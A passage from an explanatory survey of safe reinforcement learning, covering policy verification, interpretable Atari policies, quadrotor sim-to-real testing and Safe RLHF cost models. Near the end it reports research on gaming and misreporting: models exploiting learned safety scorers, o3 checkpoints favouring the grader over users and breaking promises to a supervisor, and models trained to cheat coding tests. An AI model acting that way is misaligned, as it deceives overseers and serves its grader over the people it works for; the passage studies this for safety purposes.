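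Yang and colleagues applied Reinfier to Aurora, an RL policy that sets how fast a computer sends data over a network. One property requires Aurora to slow down when delays are short but at least half of its packets are lost. Reinfier refuted this property. By varying the packet-loss threshold, it also found that Aurora is certain to slow down only when about 98% of packets are lost, which is far more informative to a developer than the refutation alone.

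The developers of whiRL, an earlier tool, had reported a proof of a related property. Reinfier's result contradicted it, and the whiRL team confirmed that the mistake was theirs. Yang and colleagues trace the mistake to an incorrect encoding of the property, which even a perfect verifier could not have corrected.

Their second program, Reintrainer, uses Reinfier during training. After several rounds of ordinary RL, it checks the required properties. If one fails, Reintrainer measures how far the policy is from satisfying that property and adjusts the penalties for the next rounds. A violation deep inside the forbidden region receives a larger penalty than one at its edge. Training stops only when the policy has converged and the verifier has proved every property.

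Yang and colleagues compared Reintrainer with the same RL algorithms without these additions. In the table, B1 and B2 are small control problems, and Tora is a cart with a rotating arm, tested with two network sizes. Each cell gives Reintrainer's result first.

| Task | Average reward | Property proved | Violations in training | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −101.9 / −103.8 | Yes / no | 96 / 117 | 878 / 197 |
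| Cart-pole | 500 / 500 | Yes / no | 15 / 0 | 192 / 60 |
| Pendulum | −132.9 / −142.9 | Yes / yes | 400 / 68 | 809 / 150 |
| B1 | −119.1 / −122.0 | Yes / yes | 256 / 160 | 84 / 80 |
| B2 | −20.8 / −20.9 | Yes / yes | 128 / 64 | 140 / 54 |
| Tora, smaller network | −50 / −50 | Yes / no | 0 / 0 | 491 / 33 |
| Tora, larger network | −50 / −50 | Yes / no | 0 / 0 | 751 / 48 |

Reintrainer's main benefit is its proofs. The differences in reward are mostly small or zero, and on mountain car and pendulum they are well within the spread between test episodes, although Yang and colleagues describe the rewards as significantly better. Reintrainer had more violations during training on four tasks, partly because it trained for more steps on three of them. It is therefore better suited to producing a safe final policy in a simulator than to learning safely on a real machine.

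The main advantage over VIPER is that each proof applies to the network that will actually run. But people can only use breakpoints to answer questions they thought to ask, while reading a tree can show them a rule they didn't expect.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained Pong policies on lists of objects instead of raw images. Their program computes simple relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles. A small network learns to play from these relations, and VIPER then turns the network into a decision tree.

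The Pong tree chose its moves mainly by comparing its own paddle's height with the opponent's, and made little use of the ball's position. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, and in 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. Following the opponent's paddle therefore worked almost as well as tracking the ball.

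Delfosse and colleagues tested this explanation by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for the trees and for ordinary networks trained on images. The networks had seemed to be playing sensibly because importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had marked the ball and both paddles. The tree could not prove anything about those networks, but it led to the experiment that exposed the same weakness in them.

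Removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the policy fixed the fault. The retrained policy played well with the opponent visible or hidden. In the normal game it averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the faulty policy, so the usual score did not reveal the fault. VIPER's original Pong tree could not have copied the opponent, because its inputs covered only the ball and the player's own paddle.

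The trees also helped reveal a faulty reward in Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earned more points than climbing to the joey, so the policies kept the kangaroo there, punching monkeys. An extra reward for moving towards the joey corrected this.

### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended the Pong experiment to 17 Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They changed each game in ways meant to make it easier or keep it about as hard. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the player.

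Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. Five of the six image-based algorithms won the normal game by 5 to 20 points but lost this version by 13 to 18. The sixth, IMPALA, won the normal game by 9 points and this version by 6, a difference small enough to be chance. So RL often produces the shortcut, but not always.

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road. When all the cars were stopped, the average score of DQN, a standard RL algorithm, fell from 27 to 0. About 130 people each practiced one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played an altered version of it. Their average scores rose in 13 of 15 games, so the changes had generally not made the games harder.

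Tree-based policies held up better, with losses under 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Changing an object's colour hardly affected policies that received objects instead of pixels, but they still did badly after most changes to the gameplay. A readable policy is easier to diagnose, but it can depend just as much on the details of its training environment.

A lower score alone doesn't show why a policy did worse. The policy might depend on a shortcut, or it might behave erratically in unfamiliar situations. In Pong, the tree suggested that the policy depended on the opponent's paddle, and removing that paddle from the inputs confirmed this.

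### Measuring interpretability

Researchers often measure a tree's interpretability by counting its nodes, but a single decision uses only one path through the tree. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) rewrite every policy as plain Python with each calculation spelled out. They use the time the program takes to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action, and the program's size in bytes as a separate proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

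They distilled about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. Trees were quick to run, but a large tree could take up more space than a small network. No type was best on every task. A tree best balanced reward and simplicity on Pong, while a small network did so on a moon-landing task. Simpler policies sometimes earned as much reward as complex ones. None solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs, but some fairly simple ones solved Pong, which has 20. The Point robot in the Goal task has 60 inputs, so it is hard to predict from these results whether a readable policy would work there.

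Computer time is an imperfect measure of human effort. One of the linear policies multiplies a car's speed by 30.830, which takes a computer almost no time but would slow most people down. Only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games, so there is the least evidence for the harder tasks.

Another common measure is agreement, or fidelity, which is the share of states in which the readable policy and the original choose the same action. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses this definition. Agreement can mislead because it treats all mistakes as equal. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which a policy that agrees with the expert in every state but one receives no reward, while a policy that disagrees in every state but one receives almost the maximum. Agreement can also be high for trivial reasons. In two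 of the Atari games in *ReShap* (2026), one algorithm's recorded data contained only one action, so a rule that always chose it would have matched the data perfectly.

For safe RL, an explanation should also describe the risk accurately. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) trains two extra networks to estimate a policy's future reward and future cost, and adds the estimates to a graph of the policy's behaviour. The error in the risk estimates stayed below 33.5%. If this is a relative error, a policy with a true cost of 30 could have an estimated cost of 20 and so seem to meet a limit of 25.

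User studies measure understanding more directly. The SILVER study gave 30 people with RL training a decision tree and several situations from Ms. Pac-Man, and asked which action the tree would choose. It recorded accuracy and trust, and *ReShap* also recorded the time taken. One question in *ReShap* gives the values "Feature 2 = 6909.615, Feature 4 = 2007.798, Feature 12 = 15111.683". A participant can follow the branches correctly without knowing what the features mean, so a right answer doesn't show that they could spot dangerous behaviour. Trust is even weaker evidence of understanding, since the importance maps in Pong would have encouraged trust in a faulty policy.

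Shefin and colleagues came closer to testing safety by asking participants to pick the safer of two agents. In another of their studies, people understood the graph about equally well with and without the risk estimates, and better than they understood explanations of single decisions. A developer could go further by planting a known fault, such as the Pong shortcut, and counting how many people find it.

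There is no shared benchmark for the interpretability of RL policies. Kohler and colleagues attribute the difficulty of creating one to the lack of an agreed definition, and offer their measurements and some of their distilled policies as a starting point. The altered Atari games are public, but they test how well a policy adapts rather than how well people can understand it. Neither set of tasks has a separate cost limit, so a developer of a safe RL algorithm would have to add one.

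## safe-control-gym: testing under disturbances and on real quadrotors

A policy can do badly after a small change in its environment, as the altered Atari games show. A robot faces such changes as soon as it leaves the simulator, because its payload varies, its battery runs down and its sensors are noisier than simulated ones. safe-control-gym, a set of simulated tasks from the University of Toronto, lets a developer introduce these differences one at a time and measure their effect on safety.

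Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* for control engineers and reinforcement learning (RL) researchers, two groups that rarely compared results. Control engineers usually start from equations that describe how a machine moves, while RL programs usually learn without them. Brunke and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had found no simulator that suited both groups and also gave the controller what engineers already know about the machine.

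### Equations, constraints and disturbances

The simulated machines are a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each has to hold still or follow a path. For the simplest quadrotor, the equation of motion is

upward acceleration = T / m − g,

where T is the total thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. safe-control-gym supplies this formula to the controller in symbolic form, so a program can use it to predict the next state or work out how the motion depends on thrust. Safety Gym keeps its physics inside the simulator.

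A developer declares a constraint as a function c of the state x and the action u, with the requirement

c(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step.

If the quadrotor must stay below 2 metres, c is its height in metres minus 2. At 1.9 metres c is −0.1, which is allowed, and at 2.05 metres it is 0.05, which is a violation. This constraint must always hold, unlike the limits on average cost in Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX.

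The developer chooses what to disturb and by how much. For example, they could draw the quadrotor's mass at random from between 27 and 33 grams, while the controller is set up for 30. Hovering at 30 grams takes 0.294 newtons of thrust. If the real mass is 33 grams, the quadrotor accelerates downwards at 0.89 metres per second squared under that thrust and drops 45 centimetres in the first second, unless the controller increases the thrust. The developer can also add noise or sudden jumps to the actions or observations, or apply an outside force such as wind to the quadrotor. A configuration file records these settings so that others can repeat the test.

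Gu and colleagues consider safe-control-gym better suited than Safety Gym to research on moving policies from simulation to hardware, because it includes so many of these imperfections.

### Controllers with and without a model

Yuan and colleagues used the tool to compare several kinds of controller:

- The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical method, calculates its responses from the equations of motion.
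- GP-MPC, a learning-based method, plans several steps ahead with the equations and learns from data how to correct them.
- The RL algorithms PPO and SAC learn without equations.
- The safe methods included PPO with a safety layer, which adjusts risky actions using learned constraints, and a filter based on a barrier function.

Yuan and colleagues gave GP-MPC a model whose physical parameters were 150% too high. Even so, before any training it performed about as well as PPO and SAC did after roughly 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It then reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. They attribute this largely to GP-MPC starting with a reasonable model.

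GP-MPC and the barrier filter also needed far fewer examples than PPO with a safety layer to reduce violations on the cart-pole task. After training, all three spent similarly little time in violation, while plain PPO improved but still spent more time in violation than GP-MPC or the filter. In a harder test, the quadrotor had to follow a path that went outside its permitted area. GP-MPC kept it inside by following the path less accurately, but PPO with a safety layer had trouble balancing accuracy with staying inside.

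The robustness tests changed the length of the pole or added noise to the force on the cart. Training PPO on poles of many lengths, a technique called domain randomisation, made it more robust. RAP trains the policy against opponents that learn to disturb it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez note that this works only if neither side becomes too strong for the other. RAP performed well with noise on the force, which it was trained against, but less well when the pole length changed. LQR and GP-MPC were less sensitive to pole length than the RL policies, but had no clear advantage against noise.

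A developer should therefore report which disturbances a policy trained on and test it on others. The comparison is weaker evidence about which family of methods is best, because the machines are small and have simple, well-known equations, which favours methods that use those equations, and because Yuan and colleagues did not try to tune every algorithm fully.

### The IROS 2022 competition

In 2022 the Learning Systems and Robotics Lab used safe-control-gym for a competition at IROS, a major robotics conference. Teams wrote a controller in simulation and submitted the code, and the organisers flew the finalists' controllers on a real quadrotor in Toronto. The lab's *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition* (2022) reports that 36 teams registered and nine took part in the final phase.

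The quadrotor, a small Crazyflie, had to fly through a series of gates in order, avoid obstacles and stop at a target. The controller received only a rough position for each gate until the quadrotor was within half a metre of it. Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, describe five levels:

| Level | Mass and inertia | Gates and obstacles | New random values each episode |
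|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Known | Known | No |
| 1 | Random | Known | No |
| 2 | Random | Random | No |
| 3 | Random | Random | Yes |
| Hardware | Those of the real quadrotor | Random | No |

At each level, a controller qualified only if it had no collisions or constraint violations in the last episode. The three fastest qualifying controllers received 20, 10 and 5 points. The three that used the least flight time and learning time over all episodes also received 20, 10 and 5 points.

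Teetaert and colleagues give scores only for the top three teams, so the published results do not show how many of the nine finalists completed each level. Those three teams completed every level, since each earned efficiency points at every level and only successful controllers were eligible for them.

| Team | Method | Safety and speed | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H² (Singapore) | Smooth planned curves, replanned near each gate | 50 | 100 | 150 |
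| Ekuflie (Argentina) | Repeated optimisation over a short time ahead | 65 | 50 | 115 |
| USTC (China) | Planned path, with a neural network to estimate mass | 60 | 25 | 85 |

None of the winners used an RL policy. USTC's network was the only learned component, and it only estimated how far the quadrotor's mass differed from the expected value. Classical planning and control did well, but RL had little chance under the rules. Time spent learning counted against a team, and every controller had to send its commands through the quadrotor's built-in position controller, which already handled much of the control. Several participants said they had little reason to use learning for this task. In a survey, participants rated the competition's relevance to learning at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for robotics.

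H² won because of its efficiency points, although it came last of the three on safety and speed. In its own simulated tests, with ten layouts flown three times each, H² had a success rate of 90%.

### Speed widens the gap

The organisers narrowed the gap between simulation and hardware by running the quadrotor's own control software inside the simulator. They checked the result with seven test controllers, each flown 30 times on real quadrotors. The simulated and real paths differed by less than 5 centimetres on average.

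Computing time caused a larger difference, because the simulator could pause for a slow program but a flying quadrotor could not. Ekuflie's simulated flights at level 3 took between 10 and 11.5 seconds, while its hardware flights took about 21, probably because the optimiser could not keep up and the controller fell back on slower flight. USTC's time rose from about 12 seconds to 15.9. H²'s simpler calculations ran fast enough, and it completed the real course in about 11 seconds. The organisers had warned teams about slow code but set no limit on computing time, and they now plan to enforce one.

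*Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's later use in a graduate class at Toronto. After two weeks in simulation, all eight student teams completed the flight course with a real quadrotor. In repeated flights of five teams' programs, the average distance between the simulated and real paths was about 9 centimetres, but the largest distance in each flight averaged 31 centimetres, so a safety margin based on the 9-centimetre average would have been much too small.

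The gap between simulation and real flight grew as students tried to fly faster, and some fast flights that had succeeded in simulation crashed in reality. A simulator that is accurate for gentle flight may leave out effects that matter near the motors' limits. Developers should validate the simulator at the highest speed they intend to use.

### What a run of clean flights proves

The competition scored safety on one episode per level, which is too few to catch a controller that crashes occasionally. Ekuflie ran its controller 100 times at level 3 and found collisions in 2% of runs and constraint violations in 4%. A controller with a true collision rate of 2% has a 98% chance of completing one run without a collision and an 82% chance of completing ten.

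The rule of thumb for failure-free tests follows from the same calculation. If each flight fails with probability p, and flights are independent, the probability of n clean flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

After 300 flights without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. After ten flights without a crash, the bound is 26%. If one of the 300 flights had crashed, the bound would be about 1.6%.

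The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same and represent the intended use. Three hundred flights around one layout give little evidence about other layouts. If the developer retrains the policy after a crash, the count starts again, because the earlier flights tested a different policy.

Showing that a quadrotor fails less than once in a million flights would take about three million flights without a failure. At 11 seconds each, these would take more than a year of continuous flying. One copy of safe-control-gym runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time and could finish in 19 to 38 days, but the bound would apply only to the simulated quadrotor. A certificate could cover every run without this testing, though it also depends on a model.

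### Testing critical moments more often

Accelerated testing reduces the number of trials by making dangerous situations common and then correcting for how often they really occur. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 traffic encounters, and an automated car crashes in a tenth of those cases. Its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 encounters. A tester now makes half of all encounters dangerous. In 1,000 tests there will be about 50 crashes, each of which counts as

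real frequency / test frequency = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash.

Fifty of these add up to 0.01 crashes in 1,000 encounters, which is the correct rate. Ordinary driving would take around five million encounters to produce 50 crashes, so this test is 5,000 times faster.

Testing this way is harder in real traffic because a dangerous situation can develop over many steps and involve several cars. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) uses RL to train the surrounding cars to create such situations. Most moments in traffic are harmless and useless for this training, so the method removes them from the data and joins the critical ones together. Feng and colleagues then tested a real automated car on test tracks with simulated traffic around it. They report that their method estimated the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000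 times faster than ordinary driving would.

The speed-up depends on the tester knowing how often each situation occurs in real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins in the example actually happened in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, the true crash rate would be ten times the estimate. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) points out that critical events on real roads are rare and expensive to collect, so the necessary data are hard to get.

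It also assumes that the tester has identified the critical moments correctly. Suppose the car also crashes in 1 of every 50,000 ordinary encounters, perhaps because its camera misreads a shadow. Its true crash rate is then three times the estimate, but the test's 500 ordinary encounters have only a 1% chance of including such a crash. This matters especially for learned policies, which can fail in situations that look easy to people, as DQN did when the cars in Freeway stopped moving.

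### A safety filter on a real quadrotor

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO with a safety filter that uses a model to predict a quadrotor's motion and changes its actions only as much as needed to keep it within its constraints. In safe-control-gym, the quadrotor had to follow a figure of eight slightly larger than the permitted area, so following it exactly would violate the constraints. With the filter and two related changes to training, 0.22% of training steps violated a constraint, compared with 82.8% for standard PPO.

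In the final simulated tests, no policy violated a constraint with the filter on, but all of them did without it. The guarantee therefore applies to the policy and filter together.

The filter's guarantee requires a limit on how far the model's prediction can be from the actual next state. The largest error measured was 0.0205 in simulation and 0.1267 on a real Crazyflie, though these figures are not directly comparable because the hardware experiment used a simpler model and longer time steps. The real data contained many outliers, and the team set the filter's limit at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. The largest real error was therefore more than twice the limit, and the guarantee did not apply whenever an error exceeded the limit. The filter also treated the constraints as soft, so it could still choose an action when no fully safe one was available.

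Each policy flew a real quadrotor five times. Training with the filter increased total reward by up to 20% over standard PPO, but by only 1.5% over PPO trained with a penalty for violations. The flights show that the method works on real hardware, but five are far too few to estimate how often it fails.

### Centimetres lost between simulators

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, measured the loss of safety more directly. They trained a policy to fly between cylindrical obstacles, adjusting a multiplier in much the same way as PPO-Lagrangian. Their constraint concentrates on the worst moments of a flight instead of adding up all the cost. Given one flight with a collision and one without, their measure scored the flight with the collision as worse 99.8% of the time, compared with 70% for a running total.

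The policy reached its goal in all 10,240 simulated flights with obstacles in the way, and collided in 0.44% of them. Tan and colleagues then moved it, without further training, to Gazebo (a more detailed simulator) and to a real quadrotor.

| Setting | Flights | Error in following the intended speed | Deepest incursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 100 | 0.068 | 0.1 mm on average |
| Gazebo | 100 | 0.077 | 18.8 mm on average, 97.1 mm at worst |
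| Real quadrotor, test cases | 10 | 0.096 | None |
| Real quadrotor, crowded course | 12 legs | Not given | None on 11 legs, 8 cm on one |

The policy became less safe in Gazebo even though its performance transferred fairly well. Its error in following the intended speed rose by only 13%, but it flew so close to the obstacles that a small difference in its path was enough to take it inside them.

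The ten test cases on the real quadrotor had no failures, which looks better than the Gazebo result but is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The policy's score on the safety measure was almost the same in both settings, at 0.836 on the real quadrotor and 0.863 in Gazebo, so the real flights had little safety margin. The limit during training was 0.35, which corresponds to staying about 26 centimetres away. The policy exceeded this limit even in the training simulator, where it averaged 0.669.

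The real obstacles represented virtual cylinders. The policy received the cylinders' positions directly, and a motion-capture system tracked the quadrotor. The quadrotor went 8 centimetres into one of these cylinders but may not have hit the real obstacle. A quadrotor that had to find obstacles with its own camera would be subject to further errors that these flights did not test.

Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles during training to make up for the gap. A margin of 10 centimetres would cover the worst incursion in either setting if the policy's errors stayed the same size. The margin would also have to include the quadrotor's radius, because a rotor hits the obstacle before the drone's centre reaches it.

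## Safe RLHF: when the measure of harm is itself learned

Unlike a quadrotor's distance from an obstacle, the harmfulness of a written answer cannot be measured with an instrument. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a neural network to predict people's judgements of harm and uses its output as the cost. The rest of the method is close to PPO-Lagrangian. The policy is a language model that observes a prompt and produces a whole answer as its action. Each answer receives one reward and one cost.

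In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and RL trains the language model to produce answers that the network scores highly. A single preference then has to cover both usefulness and safety. These can conflict, because a model that refuses every request avoids harm but is useless.

### Two judgements and two networks

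Dai and colleagues therefore collected the two judgements separately. Annotators labelled each answer safe or unsafe, considering 14 kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, introduced a dataset labelled in this way and reported a first attempt at training on it with PPO-Lagrangian.

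The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. It gives each answer a score such that

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ is the logistic function. If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 88%. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with higher scores for more harmful answers. It also learns from the safe and unsafe labels, which push the cost of harmful answers above 0 and the cost of safe ones below 0. Rankings alone would show which of two answers is worse, but not whether either is acceptable.

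Ideally, every answer to every prompt would have a cost of 0 or less. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with RL and settled for a limit on the average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

The cost limit d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. As in PPO-Lagrangian, a multiplier balances reward against cost. Training also penalises the language model for moving too far from its starting version.

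### A batch that passes with a harmful answer in it

Suppose the language model writes ten answers. Nine are harmless and have a cost of −4 each. The tenth gives instructions for poisoning someone and has a cost of +5. The average is

(9 × (−4) + 5) / 10 = −3.1,

so the batch meets even the stricter limit of −3. The multiplier then falls, and the next update puts less weight on harm.

This constraint is weaker than the one on the robot in the Goal task. The robot's cost is never negative, so a limit on its average also limits how often a very high cost can occur. A learned cost can be negative, so very safe answers can offset a harmful one. If the nine harmless answers had a cost of −10 each, the tenth could have a cost of +60 and the batch would still pass. Developers should report the share of answers with a cost above 0 as well as the average.

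The example also depends on the cost model scoring the harmful answer as harmful. If it had given the poisoning instructions a cost of −4, even a limit on the cost of each answer would not have blocked them.

### Three rounds with Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a now obsolete language model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds that produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the current model wrote new answers, a team of 70 annotators judged them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before running RL. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model and added prompts that had produced harmful answers.

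Dai and colleagues tested the models on their own evaluation prompts, and annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. They also had people compare the models' answers and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer Beaver-v3's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When the language model GPT-4 judged the answers, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

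This is good evidence that the whole procedure worked on prompts like those in the evaluation, but much weaker evidence about the multiplier, because the prompts, the labels and the cost limit also changed between rounds. A separate test compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalties, and GPT-4's judgements favoured the multiplier. Harmlessness can also improve somewhat without any constraint. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model trained with PPO for reward alone beat its starting version on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons, while Safe RLHF won 76.5%. Measuring how much the constraint adds therefore requires an unconstrained baseline.

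### Errors in the labels and the cost model

The cost model can only be as good as the judgements it learns from. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that BeaverTails annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), several language models labelled the same data, and each pair disagreed on 10–20% of the samples. The paper estimates that using a different group of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels.

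Rankings can also mislead when both answers are bad. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset. Annotators had marked the safer answer in each pair, which was not necessarily safe, and an automated filter judged 82.2% of these preferred answers unsafe. The filter makes mistakes, but a developer who treats every preferred answer as an example of safe behaviour will still train on many harmful ones.

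Dai and colleagues' cost models matched annotators' safe or unsafe labels 85–96% of the time in their own tests. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results on its own set of 1,000 prompts. The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers as safe, and human experts judged 8 of those unsafe. The experts found at least 714 safe answers in the full set, so the cost model wrongly rejected at least 628. One rejected answer, to a novelist, was that a character couldn't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith.

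Pandit and colleagues blame both sensitivity to alarming words and the ranking part of the training. Five safe answers to one prompt give five safety labels but ten pairwise comparisons, and the comparisons can push the least safe of the five above 0. Their replacement cost model learns only from absolute labels. It classed 14 of their policy's answers to 120 jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around safety training) as unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's. This test favours their policy, which was trained with the same cost model. The improvement was much smaller when people compared the two policies on 1,172 prompts. They preferred the new one on harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times, with 40 ties.

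### Stronger limits on the same learned cost

The word "certifiable" in Pandit and colleagues' title refers to a theorem about their fixed penalty. If rewards never exceed R_max in absolute value, the best policy under a penalty of at least R_max / ε has an average cost no more than ε above the limit. For example, with R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, a penalty of 100 is large enough. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate penalty by experiment, without using R_max. The theorem bounds an average of learned costs, so it doesn't certify any individual answer.

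Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test after training. They set aside some prompts, have the finished model answer them, and accept the model only if

average cost + t × s / √m ≤ cost limit,

where m is the number of answers, s is their standard deviation, and t depends on the required confidence. With 4,000 answers, a standard deviation of 4 and 90% confidence, the average must be at least 0.08 below the limit. Otherwise, the program returns no model. In 30 trials with an accepted failure rate of 10%, it never returned a model that exceeded the limit. Thirty trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 9.5%, which only just supports the claim.

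The test assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those set aside, so a newly popular jailbreak could invalidate the result. Even if the statistics are correct, the limit has no clear meaning, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safe and unsafe labels. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the differences, and therefore the ranking loss, unchanged, so nothing in that loss makes 0 the boundary between safe and harmful.

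Other successors try to control rare, severe harms. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full range of a model's harm scores with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model would score lower at every point in the range, from its safest answers to its most harmful. The trainable version adds up only the improvements, so a model could pass even if its worst 1% of answers became worse. Developers can reduce this risk by giving more weight to the worst answers. In experiments, the method produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a benchmark unlike the training data.

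Three other papers build on this approach. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) aims to reduce the resources needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the multiplier method to models that handle images as well as text. All three still depend on judgements of harm that someone has to validate.

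### Satisfying the cost model instead of its purpose

A small error in the cost model can have a large effect once a program searches for answers with high rewards. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a system that generates N answers, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of generated answers are harmful, pass the safety model and have a higher reward than any safe answer. The chance that the system returns a harmful answer is then

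1 − 0.99ᴺ,

which is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. The safety model's average accuracy gives no warning of this, because the result depends on which harmful answers it misses and how much reward they receive.

Wachi and colleagues study selection among finished answers, not training. But Safe RLHF training could strengthen the same errors, because it also rewards answers that are highly rated and score as acceptable under a learned cost model. If a harmless-sounding phrase lowers the predicted cost, RL can make that phrase more common even if the language model has no understanding of the cost model.

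A more worrying possibility is that a capable model learns what is rewarded by its *grader*, the process that scores its answers, and acts on that knowledge even when users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want.

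### A test with opposite beliefs

The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards behaviour A, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer behaviour B. The other copy's documents swap A and B. If both copies do what the grader rewards, the model is giving more weight to the grader than to the users or leadership.

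The documents need to describe opposing preferences because, if they described only the grader's preference for A, a model might infer that users also wanted A and choose it for their sake. The researchers put the information into training instead of the prompt because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as part of a test.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one RL run of OpenAI's language model o3. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The first tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader increased from the early to the late checkpoint, whether the grader was opposed by users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's preferences among those three changed much less.

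A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of promise-breaking:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
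| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. Testing only the condition in which the grader rewards honesty would have made the late checkpoint look safer, at 9% against 24%. The other condition shows how much that checkpoint's honesty depended on the grader. A test involving falsified reports gave a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but on three of four coding tests it failed to show that a model trained to please users favoured them over the grader. It also gave higher readings for two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. One model's average difference rose from 33 to 86 points.

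The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. Models also sometimes failed to recall the invented documents while working, so a small difference doesn't prove that a model isn't reward-seeking.

The o3 run had no separate cost model and no cost limit, so the study does not show whether Safe RLHF causes or prevents reward-seeking. A direct test would apply the same method to checkpoints from a Safe RLHF run and an ordinary RLHF run on the same prompts. The documents would contrast what the cost model penalises with what users consider harmful.

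### Checks that still apply

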